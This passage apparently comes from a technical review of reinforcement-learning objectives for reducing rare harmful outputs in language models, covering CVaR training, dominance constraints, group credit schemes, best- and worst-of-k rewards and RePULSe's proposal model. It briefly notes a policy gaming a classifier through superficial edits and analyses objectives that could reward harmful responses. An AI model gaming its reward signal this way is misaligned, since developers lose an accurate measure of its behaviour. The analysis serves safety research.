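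At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 60% of batches of 512 contain no harmful response, so all 26 responses in the tail are safe. Small samples also make the tail look safer than it is. Suppose one response in 100 has a harm score of 10 and the rest score 0, so the true CVaR of the worst 1% is 10. A developer who estimates this from the worst of eight sampled responses gets 10 only 7.7% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.77. More samples reduce the error, and learned sampling of bad responses, covered in a later section, avoids drawing them all from the policy.

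### One model with an adjustable tail

A developer who trains a model against the worst 10% of its responses and later prefers 30% has to train it again. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) proposed training one model that takes this percentage as an input, so that the developer can change it while the model is in use.

Their method replaces the sorting step with a threshold. In terms of cost, CVaR equals the lowest value that

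η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/a

can take for any threshold η, and a threshold at the edge of the tail gives that lowest value. Once η is fixed, each response has its own penalty, max(C − η, 0)/a, which depends only on that response and its prompt. An outcome-level goal thus becomes an instance-level reward that shifts during training.

A small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and tail fraction. Liu and colleagues work with rewards, so the tail again lies below the threshold. With a tail of 20%, each response above the threshold raises it by one unit and each response below lowers it by four, so it settles where one response in five falls below it. The policy gets the same score for all responses above the threshold and loses five points for each point by which a response falls short. Each prompt has its own threshold, so a response counts as bad only relative to other responses to the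 same prompt. This avoids confusing hard prompts with bad responses, but it also penalizes the worst fifth of responses to a harmless prompt, even if all of them are fine.

The penalty that RePO uses, max(C, 0), is the same expression with the threshold fixed at zero. Since CVaR is the lowest value over all thresholds, it can't exceed the value at zero. If the average of max(C, 0) is 0.1, the worst 5% of responses have an average cost of at most 2. Once nearly all responses are safe, RePO has almost nothing left to penalise, while the CVaR threshold drops below zero and training keeps penalising the worst of the safe responses, which may make the model less helpful. A fixed threshold makes more sense if the developer trusts the grader's boundary between safe and unsafe.

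Liu and colleagues made the model adjustable by adding five sets of parameters to its attention layers and a small network that blends the sets according to the tail fraction. The additions were about 1% of the model's size. The researchers trained Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it on the fractions in between. The table shows the results for a task based on Safe RLHF's data. Scores are costs with the sign reversed, averaged over the stated tail, so higher is safer.

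| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, worst 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, worst 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, a separate model for each column | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches four separately trained models. With the language model Gemma 4 as an outside judge, the separate models won between 52.5% and 56.4% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues report comparable performance for models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. They also trained separate models with the learned threshold, and these beat risk-averse RLHF at most of the tail fractions.

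But the third row of the table weakens the case for an adjustable model. A single model trained on the worst tenth comes within 0.06 of the adjustable one in every column, which is less than the variation between runs. It also beats the model trained on the worst 90% when the test covers the worst 80%. The toxicity task shows nearly the same pattern. There may be a trade-off on film reviews, where the model trained on the worst tenth scores 0.79 on the worst 80% and the adjustable model scores 0.90. However, results on that task varied by about 0.2 between runs. The safety task also measures only harmlessness, so it can't show how much helpfulness a model loses by training on a narrow tail, and that loss is the main reason a developer would want to widen the tail.

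Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the tail fraction. In other fields, analysts follow a regulation or try several values, and studies of energy systems often use between 1% and 10%. If users can set the fraction, they can make the model less cautious, so Liu and colleagues recommend that high-stakes applications restrict users to a tested range.

### Comparing a policy with its starting point

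CVaR summarises the tail in one number. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tries to control the whole distribution of costs by comparing the new policy with a reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning. Ideally, every quantile of the new policy's costs would be at or below the same quantile for the reference. This relation, called *first-order stochastic dominance*, guarantees that the new policy is at least as good on the mean, CVaR and every other spectral measure.

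Full dominance is hard to enforce, so their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a score instead. The score adds up the quantile gaps in the new policy's favour and has to reach a minimum κ:

∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The weights w(q) come from a spectral measure. RAD maximises helpfulness with a KL penalty, subject to this constraint. Like Safe RLHF, it enforces the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier.

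To get a gradient, Chittepu and colleagues restate the score with equal weights as a problem of *optimal transport*, which means turning one distribution into another at the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching a new cost x with a reference cost y is max(y − x, 0). The best plan matches the costs in sorted order, and its total penalty is the score. Because a small change in costs can change this exact plan abruptly, the algorithm lets each cost be matched partly with several costs in the other distribution. It finds this smoothed plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of matches until the totals are right (Sinkhorn iterations). The smoothed plan shows how much the score would change if each quantile moved.

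A response then gets a bonus for each quantile that its cost does not exceed. With four equally weighted quantiles, all better than the reference, the safest response gets four bonuses of 0.25, the next safest gets three, and the worst gets only one. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, every response outside that tenth gets the full bonus, so making a safe response even safer does not increase its bonus.

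Chittepu and colleagues simplify this calculation in a way that matters for severe harm. The exact slope of a quantile includes a division by the density of costs at that point, which they leave out because the density is unknown. In the tail, where costs are sparse, the density is low, so the exact slope would be much larger. Without the division, a response's bonus depends on its rank among the costs, not on the distance between them. The worst response therefore gets the same bonus relative to the others whether its cost is 11 or 1,000, however finely the grader scores severity.

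### A worse worst case can still pass

The score in RAD's constraint counts only improvements. Suppose four responses from the reference policy have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and four from the new policy have costs of −20, −20, −20 and 20. The first three gaps are 20 each. The fourth would be −10, but the formula sets it to zero, so with equal weights the score is

(20 + 20 + 20 + 0)/4 = 15

The score of 15 passes the minimum of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the worst cost has doubled. Safety compensation therefore recurs in a method meant to go beyond averages. The equal-weight version can be even more lenient than a limit on the mean. If the last cost were 100, the average cost would rise from 2.5 to 10, but the score would still be 15.

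Weighting the tail helps with this example. If all the weight is on the worst quarter, only the fourth gap counts, so the score is zero and the policy fails. But the same offsetting can happen within the tail. Suppose the worst quarter contains four responses, each with a cost of 10 under the reference, and the new policy changes them to −5, −5, −5 and 100. The score is 11.25, so the policy passes, even though the average cost of the worst quarter has risen from 10 to 21.25.

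The constraint also does little to repair a tail that has got worse. In the first example with all the weight on the worst quarter, lowering the worst cost from 20 to 11 leaves the score at zero. Apart from a slight smoothing effect near the reference cost, the constraint provides no training signal until the cost falls below 10.

Chittepu and colleagues account for this by proving that the spectral measure improves by the score minus the weighted sum of the gaps that got worse. In the first example with equal weights, that is 15 − 2.5 = 12.5, which matches the fall in average cost from 2.5 to −10. If no quantile gets worse, the guaranteed improvement is at least κ. They say that the worsened part typically approaches zero as training converges, but they don't report it separately. A safer constraint would cap the worsened part directly. It would reject all the examples above, and its gradient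 would act on exactly the quantiles that got worse.

### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, using seven sets of weights with three runs each. They trained on BeaverTails, the safety rankings also used by Safe RLHF, and set the Safe RLHF limit so that both methods had to lower the cost model's scores by about the same amount. The table's first results column gives the share of responses to BeaverTails test prompts that this cost model rates as safe. The other two columns come from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

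| Method | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, single 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, weight 2q | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, weight 3q² | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weight | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
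| RAD, Wang weight (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst tenth | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The paper claims that RAD models consistently give more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven RAD models give fewer. With equal weights, RAD does about as well as Safe RLHF on both tests, so comparing whole distributions doesn't seem to help by itself. The gains appear when the weights rise toward the tail. The weight 3q², which corresponds to the expected highest cost of three responses, has one of the clearer advantages on HarmBench. CVaR's lead there is smaller than the variation between runs.

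CVaR's responses scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF's under the reward model, while the 3q², exponential and Wang versions scored about the same as Safe RLHF.

The differences in the spectral measures themselves are the most useful results for assessing the objection to RAD's constraint, because they subtract the worsened quantiles from the improved ones. All seven versions improved on their own measure compared with the reference policy. The worst tenth of responses from the CVaR version had a lower average cost than the worst tenth from either the reference policy or Safe RLHF, although its average cost over all responses was higher than Safe RLHF's. This is the same kind of trade as choosing policy B over policy A. Training therefore did not produce the failure in which the tail average rises while the score passes.

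The worst response in 1,000 could still become twice as harmful while the average over the worst tenth falls. Chittepu and colleagues don't report the highest harm scores or results for any fraction smaller than the worst tenth. Their training batches pooled two responses per prompt across prompts, so they would seldom have contained a harm that rare.

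## Scoring a group of responses and dividing the credit

Some outcome-level goals have an obvious score for a group of responses. A developer who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women can sample 64 of them and measure how far the group is from an even split. But the policy-gradient step needs a number for each biography, and the group's score doesn't show which biographies helped.

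### One score for the whole group

GRPO already samples responses in groups, but the simplest way to use a group's score, giving it to every member, produces no training signal. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. *Sample What You Say* tried such a reward for ten steps, and the gradient was zero at every step.

The researchers restored a signal by comparing groups of responses with each other. They sampled 256 responses to one prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and gave each response an advantage equal to its subgroup's score minus the average of the four scores. With ordinary groups of 64, the same number of responses would have covered four prompts. The four subgroups also yield at most four different advantages.

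The comparison also penalises safe responses that share a subgroup with a harmful one. Suppose the score is the share of safe responses, and one of the 256 is harmful. Its subgroup scores 63/64 and the others score 1. The harmful response and the 63 safe responses in its subgroup all get an advantage of −0.012, while the other 192 get +0.004. Scoring each response separately would give −0.996 to the harmful one and +0.004 to all the safe ones. Over many batches the penalties on safe responses cancel out, because safe responses are in good subgroups as often as in bad ones. Both methods therefore lower the harm rate on average, but the group comparison is much noisier.

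Scoring groups against a target mix can also favour a worse policy. The researchers scored each subgroup by its *total variation distance* from the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended shares. Even a policy with exactly the right mix will rarely produce 64 responses that match the target, so chance worsens its score, sometimes enough that a worse policy scores better. In one example from the paper, the target gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 64 rare answers. A perfect policy has an average distance of 0.106, while a policy that always gives the common answer has a distance of exactly 0.1, so training on this score favours dropping the rare answers. A harm rate doesn't have this problem, because the average share of harmful responses in a group equals the policy's true harm rate.

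### The witness advantage

*Sample What You Say* proposes a separate score for each response, called the *witness advantage*. It applies when every response falls into one of a limited number of outcomes and the developer has a target share for each outcome. For a response with outcome x, the score is

A = 2 (q(x) − p̂(x))

where q(x) is the target share of that outcome and p̂(x) is its share among the *other* responses in the group. The score is positive if the outcome is too rare and negative if it is too common.

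Suppose the target is an even split between A and B, and a group of four responses is A, A, A, B. For each A, two of the other three responses are also A, so its score is 2 (1/2 − 2/3) = −1/3. For B, none of the others is B, so its score is 2 (1/2 − 0) = +1. These four scores already average zero, so subtracting the group mean leaves them unchanged, and training makes B more likely. If the group were A, A, B, B, every response would score +1/3, and subtracting the mean would reduce every score to zero, as it should for a group that matches the target.

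The formula comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between distributions. For a finite set of outcomes, its square is the sum of (π(x) − q(x))² over all outcomes, where π(x) is the policy's true share of outcome x. The derivative of the negative of this sum with respect to π(x) is 2(q(x) − π(x)), so the witness advantage estimates the changing credit that a nonlinear goal assigns to each response.

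Leaving the response out of its own count matters because a response always matches itself. Including it would add 1/G to every frequency, where G is the group size. That constant has no effect on average, but the other responses would then count for only (G − 1)/G of the frequency. Training would therefore penalise common outcomes slightly too little, and the policy would concentrate on them.

Subtracting the group mean brings back some of this bias, because each response also affects the scores of the others. With a target of 80% A and 20% B, the paper's formula for the mix that training optimizes for gives 95% A in groups of four and 80.5% A in groups of 64. The shift in total variation distance is at most 1/(G − 2), where G is the group size, and an even split isn't affected. By the same algebra, a developer could cancel the bias by multiplying every target share by (G − 2)/(G − 1) before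 calculating the scores.

### Training a model to match a stated mix

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which can describe many distributions but can't sample from them. When they asked it to flip a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training lowered this to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct value.

They trained it on 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions, with groups of 64. They tested it on 100 distributions from other families. The error in the table is the median distance from the target, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The training column leaves out one family with many rare outcomes. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

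| Method | Error, training distributions | Error, new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.477 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Prompting for a list of outcomes with probabilities | – | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each target | – | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target shares | 0.053 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.101 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

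Supervised training fits the training distributions best but damages the model's other abilities. Part of that damage may come from the training setup, because the supervised run had no KL penalty, used five times the learning rate, and was not tuned to preserve those abilities. Supervised training also requires the probability of every possible outcome, while the witness advantage requires only counts. The prompting result may be specific to small models, since the original tests of that method used much larger ones.

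The witness advantage beat the group-scalar reward less clearly than the theory suggests. On the training distributions, the group-scalar reward with four subgroups ended at a median distance of 0.55, the same as the untrained model, while the witness advantage reached 0.13. On the new families, however, the group-scalar reward removed 25% to 31% of the error, depending on the group size, and the witness advantage removed 34% to 39%. The confidence intervals overlapped at every group size.

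The size of the score matters as well as its sign. A version that gave each response only +1, 0 or −1 worked about as well for common outcomes but failed for rare ones. Suppose an outcome has a target share of 0.1% in a group of 64. If it is absent from the other 63 responses, it looks too rare, and if it appears even once, it looks too common. The sign therefore depends only on whether the outcome appears among them, and training with it raises the outcome's share to about 1.1%. On the family with many rare outcomes, the median distance ended at 0.60 with signs and 0.10 with full scores.

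The results closest to a safety problem come from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The prompt included these shares, and the model had to answer in proportion to them. Training on this task and a simpler one, drawing coloured balls from an urn, removed 80% to 92% of the error on test prompts but lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. A developer could apply the same method to skewed biographies by having a classifier assign each one to a group. But the policy could then learn to get the desired classifications through small changes, such as adding a pronoun to an otherwise unchanged text.

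The witness advantage is a poor choice when the target share of an outcome is zero, as it is for forbidden content. If exactly one of 64 responses is harmful, the harmful share among the others is zero, so the harmful response scores 2 (0 − 0) = 0. Subtracting the mean gives it −0.031, compared with −0.984 under an ordinary penalty. The squared distance is nearly flat close to its minimum, so the signal fades as the harm becomes rare, which doesn't happen with a fixed penalty for each harmful response.

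### Set reinforcement learning

Most group goals have no simple formula for each response's share of the credit. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general framework for them, *set reinforcement learning*. The policy produces a set of n responses, and a function f scores the set. The update is proportional to

(f(y₁, …, yₙ) − b) · [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | x)]

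where b is the average score of sets from the same policy. Every response in a set has the same advantage, and the signal comes from comparing sets, as in the four-subgroup method above.

An alternative is leave-one-out credit, where a response's credit is the set's score minus the score of the set without it. This can fail to penalize harmful responses. Suppose a set scores 1 if every response is safe and 0 otherwise. If it contains two harmful responses, removing either one leaves the score at 0, so both get zero credit.

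Orney and colleagues found a cheaper way to apply the framework to language models. For each prompt:

1. The policy writes N responses, with N larger than the set size n.
2. The algorithm forms all possible sets of n responses, or a random selection of them, and scores each set.
3. It subtracts the average score from every set's score.
4. Each response gets the average of these differences over the sets that contain it.

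The last step gives the *marginal set credit*. With eight responses and sets of four, each response belongs to 35 of the 70 sets, so its credit reflects its effect in many combinations. In the example with two harmful responses, 15 of the 70 sets are entirely safe, so the average score is 15/70 = 0.214. Each harmful response gets 0 − 0.214 = −0.214, and each safe one gets 10/35 − 0.214 = +0.071.

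Orney and colleagues prove that the average update from this procedure points in the same direction as the true gradient of the set score. Subtracting the average only changes the size of the step in this procedure, but it slightly biases the witness advantage. The proof assumes that a set's score doesn't depend on the order of its responses.

### When variety pays for failure

Both research groups used this framework to keep models from settling on a single way of solving problems. Their *polychromic objective* multiplies the average reward of a set by its diversity:

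f = (average reward) × (diversity)

In the earlier work, Hamid and colleagues applied this method to small simulated worlds in which an agent follows instructions or finds its way through rooms. They returned the agent to selected points in its path, let it continue eight times from each, and formed sets of four from these continuations. The resulting agents succeeded more often than agents trained with standard methods, and solved more tasks when given several attempts.

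Orney and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems, with eight responses per problem. A second language model grouped the responses by solution strategy, and a set's diversity was its number of different strategies divided by n. Their method, Poly-EPO, improved the share of test problems solved at least once in k tries by up to 20%. The model trained with GRPO solved a smaller share than the untrained model at k = 32. The number of strategies among correct solutions rose throughout training with Poly-EPO, but began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO.

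The polychromic objective can give a wrong response positive credit if it adds variety to the set. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a new strategy that fails today may succeed after more practice. It would be a serious flaw when training a model to avoid harm. Suppose a policy gives seven similar safe answers, with a reward of 1 each, and one harmful answer with a reward of 0. A set of four safe answers has one strategy and scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. A set of three safe answers and the harmful one has two strategies and scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The harmful answer therefore gets credit of +0.063 and each safe answer gets −0.009, so training would make the harmful answer more likely.

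A developer who wants varied but safe responses has several ways to prevent this:

- **A larger penalty.** In this group, the harmful answer's credit turns negative once its reward is below −1. Other groups would need other values.
- **A veto.** If any set with a harmful answer scores zero, the harmful answer gets −0.125 and each safe one +0.018. But when more than four of the eight answers are harmful, no set of four is entirely safe, so all the credits are zero.
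- **A bonus for each response.** Orney and colleagues compared their method with one that adds a diversity bonus, with weight λ, to each response's own reward. With λ at 0.5, the harmful answer in this group would get an advantage of −0.45 before any division by the standard deviation.

The bonus is the safest of the three. Orney and colleagues show that when the average reward is above λ, a response with zero reward can't have a positive advantage, however unusual it is. This is a useful guarantee if the reward measures safety, though they present it as a weakness because it stops exploration as the policy improves.

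### Scoring drafts by the final answer

A related method, *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), trains a policy to write several attempts at a maths problem and combine them. The policy writes several final answers from each randomly drawn set of attempts, and only the final answers receive a reward. A set's score is the share of its final answers that are correct, and each attempt gets marginal set credit from the sets that include it. The algorithm also compares each final answer with others written from the same set, so the policy learns to combine attempts well.

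The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with SPIRAL and with GRPO, using the same number of tokens per problem. When the models repeatedly combined their own attempts, SPIRAL solved up to 15% more than GRPO. It also needed as few as one-eleventh as many attempts to solve the same share of problems at least once. These results are for maths only.

As with Poly-EPO, a wrong attempt can earn credit, because it might contain a useful idea or an error that helps the policy detect the same error elsewhere. If a safety version rewarded only the harmlessness of the final answer, nothing would directly discourage harmful drafts. A draft with instructions for a weapon might even earn credit if it made the danger easier to recognise. This could be acceptable if no one sees the drafts. In SPIRAL, however, the same model writes the drafts and the final answers, so a developer who later used it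 without the combining step would be giving users the drafts.

### Rewarding the best of k responses

A coding system can write ten programs, run tests on each, and return the best one. The natural goal for such a system is *max@k*, the expected highest reward among k responses. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of the k responses succeeds.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* derived an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected highest reward among k responses, and *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gave another derivation. The policy writes n responses, with n at least k, and the algorithm considers every possible set of k. A response's credit is the sum of the highest rewards in the sets that contain it, divided by the total number of sets. The algorithm can compute this without listing the sets if it ranks the responses from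 worst to best. The response in position i is the best in (i − 1 choose k − 1) sets. A better response in position j is the best in (j − 2 choose k − 2) of the sets that contain both, as long as j is at least k.

Bagirov and colleagues also extended the method to responses written by a slightly older version of the policy. This lets training runs save compute by making several updates from each batch, as most do. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios of all the responses in a set and would take too long to compute, so they assume that each ratio is close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms. Their method improved max@k on coding problems by up to 3.7 percentage points over other methods.

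One of their preliminary experiments applies more directly to safety graders. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO, rewarding each program with either the share of tests it passed or a 1 only if it passed every test. Before this training, the model solved 21.1% of CodeContests problems on a single try. The graded reward raised this to 25.7%, and the all-or-nothing reward lowered it to 9.2%. This fits the earlier point that a graded score still gives a signal when every response in a group fails.

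### Why the best of k is the wrong goal for harm

Max@k ignores bad responses as long as a good one is likely to appear among the k. Suppose one policy always gives a cautious answer worth 0.8, and another is equally likely to give an excellent answer worth 1 or a dangerous one worth 0. With four responses, the first policy has a max@4 of 0.8 and the second has 0.94, so training would favour the policy that is dangerous half the time.

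When each response is scored as either harmful or safe, max@k penalises only the chance that all k responses are harmful. As shown earlier, this puts almost no weight on prompts that the model usually answers safely.

The table compares ordinary training on the average, training on the best of k, and training on the worst of k for four invented answers to the paracetamol question. The credits are for sets of two (k = 2), after subtracting the group mean. Only comparisons within a column matter, since the step size can make up for differences in scale between columns.

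| Answer | Score | Average | Best of 2 | Worst of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 0 | −0.425 | −0.067 | −0.075 |
| Evasive answer | 0.2 | −0.225 | −0.067 | −0.008 |
| Correct dose without warnings | 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.017 | +0.042 |
| Correct dose with warnings | 1 | +0.575 | +0.150 | +0.042 |

Best-of-2 training penalises the dangerous dose no more than the evasive answer. More generally, best-of-k training always gives the k lowest-scoring responses in a group the same credit, however bad the worst one is.

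Max@k suits a safety goal in one situation: when the developer always generates k responses and shows only the one that a grader rates safest, the others may do no harm. The grader then has to be right every time the system is used, and a larger k makes it more likely that the selected response is one the grader misjudged. Max@k is also unsuitable for an agent that acts in the world, because an attempt that deletes a file or sends a message takes effect before anyone can discard it.

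### Rewarding the worst of k responses

The sign reversal that trains against any harmful response in k tries also works with graded costs. It then lowers the expected highest cost among k responses, one of the tail measures described earlier. In the last column of the table, the dangerous dose gets by far the largest penalty and the two best answers get equal credit. This version no longer rewards making a good answer better, so the developer would need to add a separate reward for helpfulness.

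The method has a practical advantage over training on CVaR because its estimate of the expected highest cost is unbiased for any number of tries k up to the number of sampled responses. A CVaR estimate from a few responses tends to understate the risk in the tail. A group of eight responses can give an unbiased estimate for eight tries, but not for a million.

With yes-or-no costs, the method also gives no training signal when harmful responses are common. If fewer than k responses in a group are safe, every set contains a harmful one, so all sets have the same cost and all advantages are zero. Graded costs help because a set's cost falls when its worst response is less harmful.

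RAD, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, comes close to this goal when it uses the weights 2q and 3q², which correspond to the highest cost among two and among three responses. But RAD requires a minimum improvement over a reference model rather than minimising the highest cost, so we can't tell from its results how well the reversed max@k routine would work. A direct test would be to train one policy with worst-of-k credits and another with a fixed penalty for each harmful response, using the same grader and the same number of samples.

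### Several answers in one response

A developer can sometimes avoid dividing credit between responses by asking for the whole set in one response. For example, Puri and colleagues trained a model to write lists of three diagnoses, and GRPO can compare several such lists in the usual way.

A list also makes variety easier to produce. Suppose a policy assigns three diagnoses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and samples from them accordingly. Three separate responses will include all three diagnoses only 11% of the time, and will include 1.9 different ones on average. In a list, each diagnosis can depend on those already written, so the policy can learn to include all three every time. The same approach could allow some balance requirements to be applied to a single response. A grader can check whether one answer to a political question presents several views fairly, but would need many answers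 to find out whether a model that gives one view at a time favours some over others.

Training is probably necessary for this to work well, at least in small models. *Sample What You Say* prompted its untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model to list outcomes with probabilities, and the median distance between the lists and the targets was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the whole response gets one score, the credit problem recurs within the list. A list with two good diagnoses and one dangerous recommendation has a single advantage, which raises or lowers the probability of all three together. Scoring each item separately and applying that score to the item's own tokens would reduce this problem. The safety score of the list should be that of its worst item, because the reader sees all the items at once and a safe one doesn't make up for a harmful one.

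Lists don't protect against repeated requests either. If a user sends the same prompt again, the policy generates a new list without the old one in its context, and each list is another chance for a harmful item to appear.

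## Finding rare harmful responses in training and testing

The rewards described so far score only responses that the policy writes itself, so they can't penalize a harm that never appears in them. When the harm rate is 0.1%, about 94% of groups of 64 responses contain only safe ones, and neither a larger penalty nor a score for the whole group changes anything in those groups. With GRPO, a larger penalty often changes nothing in the other 6% either, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone harmful response an advantage of −7.9 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000.

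To train against a rare harm, a developer has to get examples of it from a second model that writes them or from prompts that make the model produce them often.

### How the signal fades

Successful training makes the examples scarcer still.

| Harm rate | Groups of 64 with a harmful response | Average number of groups until the first one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 157 |
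| 0.0001% | 0.0064% | about 15,600 |

A simple model shows roughly how much this slows training. Suppose the policy can give only two responses, a harmful one with probability p and a safe one, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of harm. With a reward of 1 for the safe response and 0 for the harmful one, the average policy-gradient step lowers the log-odds by α·p(1 − p), where α is the step size. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. When p is small, each step therefore lowers p by about α·p², so 1/p grows by about α per step. With a step size of 0.1, getting from 1% to 0.1% takes about 9,000 steps, and getting from 0.1% to 0.01% takes another 90,000.

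In real language models, responses share parameters, so training can change the probability of a response it never samples. Stephen Zhao and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that this probability can fall when training penalises similar responses or makes other responses more likely. But a developer can't count on this for a harm that looks nothing like the sampled ones.

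### A target that favours bad responses

Zhao and colleagues propose a training method, RePULSe, that keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a search for the policy's worst responses. They first define a *target*, a distribution that reweights the policy toward low rewards:

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(−β r(x, y))

Here β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. (It is not the KL coefficient, which used the same symbol in an earlier formula.) The factor π(y | x) keeps the search on responses that the policy might give.

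Suppose β is 1, one harmful response has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of −5, and every other response has a reward of +2.

| Response | Probability under the policy | exp(−r) | Product | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.001 | 148.4 | 0.148 | 52% |
| All others | 0.999 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 48% |

The probability of the harmful response rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2. A larger β makes the shift much stronger. At β = 5, a harmful response with a probability of one in a billion would make up more than 99.999% of the target. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with β between 5 and 30, and used smaller values with a reward model whose scores covered a wider range.

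### The proposal model and its weights

The formula doesn't tell a developer how to draw a response from the target. Drawing from the policy and keeping the bad responses would bring back the original shortage. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model, the *proposal model* q, to imitate the target. It can start as a copy of the policy, and it keeps learning while the policy changes. For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

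1. The proposal model writes several responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The algorithm gives each response an *importance weight*, π(y | x) exp(−β r(x, y)) / q(y | x), and scales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It uses the weighted responses to move the proposal model closer to the target.
4. The policy writes its own responses, which provide an ordinary policy-gradient step.
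5. The algorithm updates the policy with that step and an added loss that lowers the probability of the proposal model's responses in proportion to their weights.

The weights correct for the proposal model's mistakes. In the example above, suppose the proposal model gives the harmful response 30% of the time instead of 52%, and spreads the other 70% over the safe responses in the same proportions as the policy. A harmful sample then has a weight of 0.148/0.3 = 0.49, and a safe one has a weight of 0.135/0.7 = 0.19. If three of ten samples are harmful, scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives those three a combined weight of 52%, which matches the target. With only a few samples, the correction is biased.

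The combined update to the policy points in the direction

E_π[(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)] − w E_σ[∇ log π(y | x)]

where the first average is over the policy's responses, the second is over the target, and w is the weight on the added loss. Zhao and colleagues found that w usually worked best between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values lowered the average reward too much.

The proposal model's loss affects how many kinds of harm it covers. RePULSe minimises the average of log(σ/q) over responses from the target, which is large if the target contains a kind of harm that the proposal model almost never writes. This pushes the proposal model to learn many kinds of harm. Averaging log(q/σ) over the proposal model's own responses would let it repeat a single bad response. With a simpler version of RePULSe's loss, the proposal model could also get stuck on one response, because when all the samples for a prompt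 were the same, the loss made that response still more likely. A *contrastive* version, which subtracts a second average so that identical samples cancel out, avoided this and gave better results.

### What the added loss changes

By the chain rule, the second term of the update is the gradient of

−w log E_π[exp(−β r)]

The logarithm of an average fails the linearity test, so the goal RePULSe adds is outcome-level. But on a single prompt, lowering the logarithm is the same as lowering the average inside it, which an instance-level penalty of exp(−β r) would also do. The benefit on a single prompt comes from the distribution the samples are drawn from. Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison and tested a reward with this kind of exponential penalty as one of their baselines.

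The logarithm does matter across prompts. If responses are either harmful or safe and β is large, the added goal is close to the logarithm of each prompt's harm rate, so cutting one prompt's rate from 0.1% to 0.01% counts as much as cutting another's from 10% to 1%.

In the two-response model, this speeds up training considerably. With rewards of −5 and +2 and p = 0.001, the ordinary term lowers the log-odds of harm by 0.007 times the step size. With w = 0.1 and β = 1, the added term lowers them by a further 0.052 times the step size. At β = 5, nearly all of the target remains harmful as p falls, so the added term stays at about 0.1 and each tenfold reduction in p takes about the same number of steps. These figures assume that the proposal model has already found the harmful response.

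Zhao and colleagues tried something close to treating the proposal model's responses as a GRPO group, which would avoid the need for a special loss. They used the average reward of the bad responses as the baseline. Bad responses that scored above this average therefore had positive advantages, and the policy quickly learned to write them.

### Results on small models

In the first experiment, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and any completion with a token from a short list, mostly swear words, counted as bad. The completions were short enough that the researchers could add up the probability of every bad one to get the exact probability of harm, instead of estimating it from samples.

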